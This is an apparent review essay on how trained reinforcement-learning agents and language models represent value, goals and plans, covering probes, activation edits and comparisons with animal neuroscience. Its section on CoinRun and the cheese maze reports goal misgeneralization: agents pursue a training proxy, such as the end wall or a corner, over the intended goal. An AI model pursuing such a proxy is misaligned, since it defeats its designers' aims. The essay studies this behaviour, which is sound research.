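In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose activity at each step depends partly on its activity at the previous one. They used prediction errors to adjust its weights over many related tasks, then froze the weights. The network still learned new tasks from reward because its activity carried a record of recent actions and outcomes. Some units tracked the value of the options, and prediction errors calculated from the network's value output reflected the structure of the task. Learning from reward can therefore happen in a network's activity as well as in its weights, and value-like activity in a trained network need not be the signal that trained it.

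In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer became active at regularly spaced locations, like the grid cells found near the hippocampus. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete later showed that such units depend on particular design choices, which weakens the result as an explanation of why brains have grid cells.

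Banino and colleagues also built the network into an agent that stored the grid activity that occurred at its goal. When they replaced the stored activity with activity from another place, the agent went there instead. The stored activity therefore meets the definition of a goal representation, although the designers had given the agent a dedicated input for the goal.

The virtual rodent was closer to an animal experiment. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) simulated a rat's body with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and trained one network to control it in four tasks, including jumping over gaps and collecting orbs in a maze. The network had a "core", which learned by estimating value, and "policy" layers, which produced the movements. Core activity typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds and differed between tasks, while policy activity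 changed within a second and was more similar across tasks.

Silencing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump. Silencing core units left the jump intact, but the virtual rodent sometimes missed the orb it was jumping towards. This resembles a double dissociation, though it rests on a few movements in two trained networks. Merel and colleagues had also built in the division by letting only the value estimate train the core. The methods recovered this known division, so the experiment is mainly a check on them, and one that nobody can run on a real rat.

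Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, compared a later version with real rats. According to *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, they trained the controller with reinforcement learning to imitate recorded rat behaviour. The network's activity predicted activity in the rats' striatum and motor cortex better than any feature of the rats' movements did. In a 2025 correction, they reported that a software bug had wrongly excluded some well-tracked neurons, and they reanalysed the data. The comparison concerns how a brain controls a body and doesn't show what the rats or the network were pursuing.

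### Value-like activity in robots trained by imitation

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for value-like activity in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. These models had learned only by copying demonstrations, so their training did not require them to estimate reward.

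The researchers collected 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks, such as pushing a plate or putting a bottle on a rack. They labelled each frame in a successful attempt with 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining, which gives about 0.90 with 10 steps to go and about 0.37 with 100. They labelled every frame in a failed attempt 0. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the frozen networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that a probe explained, for the best layer of each network.

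| Source of the probe's input | R² on new attempts at familiar tasks | R² on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot model) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot model) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's body position | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A probe might have learned which tasks are easy or how late in the attempt a frame came. To rule this out, Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. Probes on Pi0.5 scored the right frame higher in about 92% of pairs, averaged over ten runs, compared with 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

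The signal therefore reflects more than task and time, but it may not be the robot's own estimate of value. DINOv2 and CLIP did nearly as well, although neither was built to control a robot. An image of a plate almost at its destination contains much of what a probe needs to predict success. Even with a random projection, which involves no learning, the probe reached an R² of 0.39 on unfamiliar tasks.

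A more direct test is to change the instruction while keeping the image the same. If the probe measured progress towards the instructed goal, its score should usually fall when the instruction no longer matched the attempt. One probe's score was higher for the original instruction in only 53.7% of pairs, and in two other tests the average score was slightly higher for the wrong instruction. The activity changed with the instruction, but the probe's score did not reliably measure success at the instructed task.

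Zhang, Nie and colleagues also used the probe to choose between actions. Pi0.5 generated 16 short sequences of movements, a simulator ran each one, and the selection rule used the probe's score to help pick one. Success at pushing the plate rose from 26.7% with the robot's usual method to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% when the rule picked a sequence at random. The gain was smaller on the bottle rack and almost zero on a drawer task. The rule also used the simulator's reports of success and reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the probe alone. The gain also doesn't show that the robot uses this information when it acts alone, because the researchers added the selection step.

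### What changes a critic's estimate

Researchers don't need to train a probe for value in an agent with a critic, because the critic's output is the value estimate. They can instead test which features of a situation change it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), using an agent trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and plus or minus 0.1 for changes in health.

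Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 situations from just before the agent collected a diamond and edited each one into four versions: with both the diamond and the pickaxe, with only one of them, or with neither. The critic gave its highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random ranking. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. The critic also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

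The critic's estimate also depended on the agent's needs. In 82.3% of cases, visible water raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and the result for food was similar. Unlike the salt-deprived rats, which responded to a need they had never had before, this agent had often been thirsty during training, so an ordinary learned value could explain its result.

Because each achievement is rewarded only once, less reward remains as the agent collects more. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, but the tools and materials it carries show much of what it has done. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from early and late in an episode. In 89.1% of episodes, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both the early and the late situation.

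In 69% of episodes the agent walked into lava, which ended the episode with no penalty. The critic's estimate just before was negative in 72% of these cases. A negative estimate means the critic predicted more loss than gain from then on, but it doesn't identify lava as the agent's destination.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world. Editing the input gives good evidence of what the critic's estimate depends on, stronger than a correlation would. But a critic could learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together are worth about 1 without representing what happens when the agent uses the pickaxe.

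*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) explains why values for a single goal may not be enough to work out the world's structure. In a maze with one rewarded exit, two cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the value after an action can't be used to tell which of the two it leads to. Values for several goals can distinguish the cells, because two cells equally far from one exit may be at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues used this method to recover almost perfect models of small gridworlds, with 4 goals when wind disturbed the agent's moves and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

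### Training for value and training for action

Two agents can solve the same maze but organize their activity differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks on a labyrinth modelled on one built for mice, where the route to the goal involved six two-way choices. One network used DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and picks the best. The other used PPO, which trains the choice of action directly, with help from a critic. The networks were identical except for their output layers.

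Similarity analysis showed that DQN represented two positions similarly when the maze's symmetry made them equivalent, and therefore equal in value. PPO represented positions similarly when they called for the same action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so the overlap between the two groupings was too small to explain the difference. DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from fresh experience, so the researchers trained a third agent that learned values from fresh experience. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective is a more likely cause of the difference than the use of stored experience.

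Value-based training can discard information that an agent needs in order to act. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, studied agents in which a high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy chooses the movements. The high level passes on a compressed description of the subgoal, Z. They measured what the compression loses as

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z)

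This is the information about the best action A that the full goal G would still add for an agent that already has the state S and the description Z. If Z is enough to determine the value V exactly, then

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is the information the goal adds about the action once the value is known, and the second is how much of that information Z contains. In the middle of the corridor, with the goal equally likely to be at either end, the first term is one bit. If Z contains only the distance to the goal, the second term is zero and the whole bit is lost, but including the direction as well raises the second term to one bit, so nothing is lost.

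Hyeon and colleagues checked this in a four-by-four grid with two movable cubes, small enough for them to calculate every quantity exactly. Success depended much more on whether Z preserved the best action than on whether it preserved value. A description that kept only the goal's direction still led to success, while one that kept only its value often did not.

They then trained larger agents on simulated robot tasks, learning Z either from value estimation or together with the low-level policy. Training Z with the policy raised success from 16% to 41% on a task with three cubes, and from 5% to 53% on an image-only cube task. Poor value estimates don't seem to explain the gap, because the estimates rose reliably along the best route to the goal. On one task with two cubes, however, a simpler agent with no subgoals succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 42% for the agent that learned Z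 with the policy.

### When actor and critic disagree

An agent's actor and critic can end up favouring different things. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of this result.

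Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of which parts of the image influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

Given the results so far, the actor and the critic could both have learned to respond to the end wall. To test whether they had learned different things, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being next to the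 wall.

This can happen because the critic, which predicts reward, and the actor, which chooses actions, could learn different shortcuts during training. The wall was a reliable sign that the coin was close, so the critic could use it to predict reward. Moving right nearly always led to reward, so the actor could learn to do that. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never had to act beyond the wall and the mismatch never showed up in training. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's predictions. The two shared the layers that process the image, so a shared representation does not guarantee that the actor will move towards what the critic assigns high value to.

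It is less clear whether the actor had a target. "Move right" could be a goal or a habit, like that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value. Either way, the critic's estimate poorly predicted where the agent would go.

### What a successful probe licenses

When a probe succeeds on new data, we can infer that the activity contains information about the label, as with a decoder in the brain. With a matched control, we can also rule out the shortcuts that the control held constant. The inference applies only to data like the test data. On another robot benchmark, Zhang, Nie and colleagues' probe on Pi0.5's image features had an R² of 0.87 for familiar tasks and −0.85 for unfamiliar ones, which is worse than always guessing the average.

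A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't compute the labelled quantity, because the probe may compute it from something else. If the reward in the five-cell corridor is always on the right, a linear probe given only the agent's position can explain 99.6% of the variation in value. A network that tracked only position would then seem to represent value. Moving the reward to the left end would reveal the mistake, because the probe's predictions would stay the same while the true values reversed.

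The label chosen for a probe can also obscure what the agent's activity represents. Distance to a goal determines value when the reward is fixed, but it also describes where the agent is relative to the goal, so the same probe could be called a value probe or a goal probe. In CoinRun's training levels, distance to the coin, distance to the wall and expected reward all change together, so a probe trained on those levels could predict any of the three from activity that tracked only one.

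Researchers therefore need situations in which the candidates differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels "distinguishing" and illustrates them with a game that rewards an agent for opening chests with keys. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect keys it doesn't need. A goal probe needs the same test as a goal decoder in an animal, with two targets of equal value and distance and some trials on which the agent makes a mistake.

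Even a probe that passes this test may pick up information that the agent doesn't use, so researchers studying plans in Sokoban agents and value units in language models have also changed the activity they were probing. In CoinRun, a perfect probe of the critic's value would have shown the highest value at the end wall, but the agent would still have run straight through it.

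## Interventions on plans, targets and value inside trained agents

A critic's estimate may not show where an agent is going, but other activity inside the agent might. To find such activity, researchers have edited the internal activity of trained agents and watched what the agents did. They can set any single unit to any value, which an experimenter can't do with an optic fibre in an animal's brain.

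### The maze network and its cheese

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a block of 25 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside the network for whatever directed it to the cheese (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

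The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Eleven were active at the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in another place in the different maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly through the cheese's location.

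The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a place they chose. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, but they couldn't send it everywhere. They scored each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the direct path. The mean score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wasted move less than 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

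It is less clear that these channels represent a goal. When the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, the channels could still mark the cheese's location. In the ten-well maze, by contrast, the rats' orbitofrontal activity indicated the wrong well when a rat was about to visit it. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding an extra copy of it had no effect. We would expect this if the channels recorded where the cheese was. If they set how strongly the agent was drawn to it, the extra copy should have increased the attraction, unless the attraction was already at its limit.

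*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* looked at a later layer of the same network, where many channels indicate "go up" or "go right". These directions led to the cheese when it was in its usual corner, but often led to the top right when it was elsewhere. So activity nearer the agent's output seems to track where the agent goes more closely than the cheese channels do.

### An agent with several targets

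The maze had only one object to collect. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on a game called Heist, in which it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels in this agent's network responded to every object, at different levels of activity.

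In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent could go straight to any of the four objects, but it took the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every unit in one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time, and it still found its way around the maze. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time.

The edit changed the agent's target cleanly, but it may have done so indirectly. Activity in this layer is strongly negative at the start of a game and rises towards zero as the agent collects things. Adding a constant may therefore make the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key. The edit would then change the agent's record of its progress, and the new target would follow from that. According to the thesis summary, such large edits also push the network into states it never reaches by itself.

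A second edit kept activity within its normal range. It set activity to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent entered the fourth every time. When the experimenter shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided those three arms and took whichever key was in the fourth. So the edit acted on places rather than objects.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no model of the game. The agent is a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move.

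Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better with the agent's internal activity than with the picture of the board, so they were not just computing the solution from the layout. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to marked squares.

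The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When the researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it fifteen more passes through its layers, the arrows better predicted what it went on to do. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short, blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. This looks like an agent evaluating its plans, but the evidence for this consists of examples the researchers picked.

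The evidence that the agent uses the plans is stronger. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. To make it choose the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from untrained probes.

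| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Same, untrained probes | Box takes the long way | Same, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In these experiments, then, the agent changed its route and kept its destination.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made a stricter test on a similar agent, using difficult levels from a standard collection. They call a plan "causally represented" if it meets two conditions. A simple probe must be able to read the agent's future actions from its present activity, and changing that activity must change the actions to match the probe's new reading. Their edit was the smallest one that raised the probe's output to a chosen level α:

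h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the activity, p is the list of the probe's weights, and h·p is the probe's output. If α is 30, the edit raises an output of 10 to 30 and leaves an output of 35 unchanged.

Editing the direction in which a box would move had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck, which the agent tended not to follow. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

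They also trained a probe to predict which marked square would receive the next box, which is the closest thing to a target in this game. Editing its output worked only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% on the more generous count. But this probe predicted much less accurately than the box-direction probe, so the edits may have failed only because it wasn't reading the right activity. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes re-targeting as infeasible in Sokoban. A level is solved only when every marked square has a box, so the agent has no other overall goal to switch to.

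The agent also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared. Apparently it had learned to stall while its plan improved.

### How the plan forms, and whether the agent compares values

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes, because individual channels of the network stand for directions. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carried parts of paths this way. Wiping those channels' memory of the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. When only 37 path channels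 were wiped, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, the share still fell by 41.3%.

The researchers could also see in the network's weights how it builds a path. One set of connections starts short segments beside the boxes and the marked squares. A second set, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthens each segment one square at a time, usually in a straight line but sometimes round a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. If a segment runs into one, the same kernels carry that activity back along the segment, which erases the segment and leaves room for another route.

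Where two routes for the same box diverge, the channels for the different directions inhibit each other, so a slightly stronger one soon suppresses the others. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps. Deleting the inhibitory connections left both routes active.

Neither study found the agent estimating the reward from each complete plan and choosing the plan with the highest estimate. In the 2024 study, a probe could recover the critic's estimate almost perfectly from activity across the whole board. But every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the probe probably relied on the number of squares the agent still had to cross. Probes on single squares showed no sign of separate values for rival plans. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing values.

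The competition between channels does something similar by simpler means. In the 2025 paper, the researchers compare path activity to the value of an action, because the activity spreads from good and bad outcomes and the stronger activity wins. But path activity does not reflect a route's length, even though an eight-step route earns 0.4 less reward than a four-step one. The shorter route usually wins because its segments join up sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent therefore behaves as if it preferred short routes, without storing how much better they are. Hayden and Niv suggested that animals, too, can often choose without calculating what their options are worth.

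### Language models that choose the worse move

Language models can also act as agents if a program describes the situation to them and carries out the action they write. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In a task called Grid, the model had to reach a stated goal on a five-by-five map. It could see only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. In WebShop, it searched a simulated shop for a product that matched an instruction.

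The models performed poorly on both tasks. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 12.6% of maps and often moved back and forth between the same squares. Luo and colleagues tested whether such a model lacked the information to do better. They trained linear probes to rank the available actions by value, using the model's activity from before it began its answer.

| Model | Grid: probe right, model wrong | Grid: model right, probe wrong | WebShop: probe right, model wrong | WebShop: model right, probe wrong |
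|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. It shows that the models' activity contained enough information for a linear probe to rank the actions, but not that the models had ranked the actions themselves and then failed to use that ranking. The Grid probe may have done some of the evaluating itself, because the researchers trained it on correct answers from 1,200 maps, whereas the models had only their instructions. However, the probe also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't relying on straight-line distance to the goal.

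The Grid result is also ambiguous between value and target, because Luo and colleagues defined an action's value by distance to the goal:

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g)

Here s_a is the square that action a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the number of steps between them on the map as the model knows it. In the middle of the five-cell corridor with the goal on the right, stepping right has value −1 and stepping left has value −3. If the goal moves to the left end, the two values swap, so this may be a goal probe as much as a value probe. WebShop is better in this respect, because the researchers estimated a product's value by letting the model continue 40 times after clicking on the product and averaging the rewards.

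### Reading value and changing choices

If the probe has found the value a model uses, pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction should change its choice. Luo and colleagues found that this had little effect when they scaled the push to the change in value they wanted. Larger pushes worked in some layers but not others.

They had more success with an edit learned from examples, which they call Natural Value Transport. In Grid, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or blocked. For each pair, they recorded the change in the values the probe read, Δv, and the change in the model's activity, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B to make BΔv as close as possible to Δh. To make an action look better by some amount, they multiplied that amount by B and added the result to the activity. This shifted the models' preferences more consistently,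 especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size and edits from a scrambled version of B did not.

A made-up case with two units shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose that whenever an action improves, unit 1 rises by 1 and unit 2 by 3. Unit 2 also varies for other reasons, so the probe relies on unit 1, but the model's choice depends on unit 2. Pushing along the probe's direction raises only unit 1 and leaves the choice unchanged, while the learned edit raises both units and changes the choice.

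The example also shows why the learned edit may not edit value. Unit 2 could record where the obstacles are. The Grid edit came from marking squares as blocked, so it might work by making the model act as if a square were blocked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt in this way may alter more than value.

They then used the probe to pick the better action at each step and the learned edit to push the model towards it. Success in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Rewards in WebShop also rose for all three. These gains are modest, given that the Grid probe had ranked the best move first in at least about 98% of states. The edit often failed to make the models take the action picked using the probe.

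### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, borrow their terms from neuroscience. They studied models answering mainly mathematical and scientific questions, and defined the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the model will go on to get it right. They used TD errors to train a small probe to estimate this value from one layer's activity. Then they ranked the layer's units by the size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest-ranked. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the units, and they call these remaining units value neurons.

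They found "dopamine neurons" in a similar way. At the end of each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the answer many times and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over a paragraph, the prediction error is 0.5 (with no discounting). They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's activity and labeled the units it relied on most as dopamine neurons. They trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction.

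To test the value neurons, they set the top 1% of them to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In layer 2, this cut its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 75.2% to 37.0%. In layer 5, accuracy fell to 1.2%. They compared this with zeroing four other sets of units of the same size:

| Units set to zero | Accuracy, layer 2 | Accuracy, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% |
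| Random units | 77.0% | 73.4% |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next word | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Units with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% |

Zeroing the layer-2 value neurons also impaired the model on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specific to reward. But reasoning takes many more steps than recalling a fact, so a general fault would have more chances to cause an error. If a fault ruined 1% of steps, a 100-step answer would have no ruined steps only 37% of the time, compared with 99% for a one-step answer. Ruling out a general fault would require the other half of a double dissociation, an edit that impairs recall and spares reasoning.

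The researchers describe these experiments as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". They note that probes trained on different answers might select different units. The selected units might also overlap with the few units with unusually large activity in such models, and zeroing those could harm the model whatever they represent.

The name "value neurons" is partly justified. Before the model has written anything, the units' activity weakly predicts whether it will succeed. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, this activity identifies the one it will get right 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the length of the question. Zeroing the units made the model worse at mathematics, but that doesn't show that the model uses them to judge its chances of success. A more specific test would be to raise their activity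 and check whether the model became more confident in a weak line of reasoning or stuck with it for longer.

The name "dopamine neurons" implies more and has less evidence behind it. In animals, part of the evidence that dopamine signals a prediction error is that changing dopamine changes what they learn. Xu and colleagues show units whose activity can help predict an error, with examples where it peaks at a key step and dips at a mistake. They do not show that these units teach the model anything, and the model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Using the probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs raised average accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random, but the researchers' search procedure made that choice, not the model. Xu and colleagues say they use both names by analogy, and "prediction-error units" would be a safer name for the second group.

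### Competence, preference and target

Some of these edits made the agent worse at its task, some changed which action or route it preferred, and a few changed its destination.

| Edit | Effect | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raising one cheese channel at a chosen place (Mini and colleagues) | The agent often goes there | Target, in part |
| Adding a constant to a whole layer in Heist | The agent takes the green key first | Target, perhaps by way of recorded progress |
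| Adding probe patterns to squares in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | The agent takes the longer route and still solves the level | Preference among routes |
| Wiping the memory of path channels (Taufeeque and colleagues) | The agent solves fewer levels | Competence |
| Adding the learned value edit (Luo and colleagues) | The model chooses better moves towards the same goal | Preference among actions |
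| Zeroing value neurons (Xu and colleagues) | The model solves fewer problems | Competence |

A loss of competence is the least informative of these effects, because the agent could have lost its estimate of value, its target, or something that both depend on. A change of preference is more specific, but an agent may still switch routes because the edit altered its values, its map or its plan.

The two edits that changed the target went further than the laser pulses in the ten-well maze, which made rats go wrong but did not let the experimenters choose the well. But both edits may have worked by changing what the agent registered about its situation, such as where the cheese was or which keys it already had. In the language-model experiments, each task had one fixed aim and the researchers measured only how well the model achieved it, so an edit that gave the model a different aim would have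 looked like a loss of competence.

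## Applying the animal tests to artificial agents

An experimenter can recognise a change of target only if the agent has more than one thing to pursue, as the rats did in Basu and colleagues' experiment with ten wells. The animal tests detect such changes well, but they also rely on things a trained agent may lack, such as bodily needs and the ability to learn during the test. Before applying a test to an agent, we need to ask what the agent must have for the result to be meaningful.

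### Prediction errors after training

In most deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks with many layers, the training procedure computes the prediction error and uses it to adjust the weights. This computation stops when training ends, and the finished policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. If an experimenter removed the reward for the coin in CoinRun, the finished agent would have no way to detect the change.

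Withholding a reward is therefore a sensible test only for an agent that can still learn while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network could do this, and so can some language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice to reach a reward. The model improved over 30 rounds, using only the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. They split its activity into simpler features and found one that correlated at 0.58 with the errors of a simulated TD learner. Switching this feature off made the model play worse and behave less like a TD learner. Switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make its behavior less like a TD learner's.

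This is better evidence than Xu and colleagues have for their "dopamine neurons", because changing the feature changed how well the model learned the game. Llama also had features that tracked errors in a sequence of items without rewards, much as dopamine in Costa and colleagues' rats responded when neutral cues came in the wrong order. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) examines transformers, the type of network behind most language models, after training on a family of tasks. With their weights fixed, these networks appeared to correct their value estimates as they processed new experience, and the estimates improved as experience accumulated.

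### A need that changes a cue's pull

Incentive salience requires a current state that can strengthen or weaken a cue's attraction without new learning. Most agents have no such state, though designers sometimes add one. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) observe their own internal condition and get reward for bringing it closer to a set point. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a motivational signal, modelled partly on "wanting", that adjusts an agent's learning and decisions to its internal state.

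Such a state makes the test possible, but the agent could still fail it. If the agent has often been short of energy during training, it can learn a separate value for that condition, as the thirsty Crafter agent may have done. A counterpart of the Dead Sea salt experiment would use a combination of cue and need that the agent had never encountered, and would count only its first response. A further criterion, based on the κ model, is that the need should mainly raise the pull of the second of two cues that come in a row before a reward.

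An agent can also be drawn to a cue that is useless for its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a map. Some maps contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. This looks a little like a rat gnawing a lever, but nothing in the task could change how attractive the key was from one moment to the next. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is closer to a stored value than to "wanting".

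### "Liking" and the identity of a reward

Researchers have no accepted measure of "liking" for artificial agents. A rat's face reacts to sugar whether or not the rat pursues it, but an agent's only outputs are usually the actions that training has shaped, so it has no separate reaction to observe. A language model can write that it enjoyed something, but it learned such sentences from people. If Dayan is right that "liking" is a quick early estimate of long-run worth, researchers could look for such an estimate in an agent when a reward arrives, though they would have to distinguish it from the agent's ordinary value estimate.

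The identity of a reward is easier to test, provided that the agent had a reason to learn it. Suppose a red object and a blue object always give a reward of 1. A critic that represents only "an object two steps away" will predict reward perfectly, and the agent will do well without encoding which object is which. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make a related point about goals in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. A person walking to a park can treat all routes as equivalent until they also want coffee. Then the routes that pass a café become a separate category. So if researchers find no evidence that an agent encodes reward identity, the reason may be that its training didn't require it.

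### Moving the goal

The tests of goal location carry over best, because an experimenter can move an agent's target at will and edit its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. Even on the largest maps, the probe's predicted goal location was on average less than two squares from the real one. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

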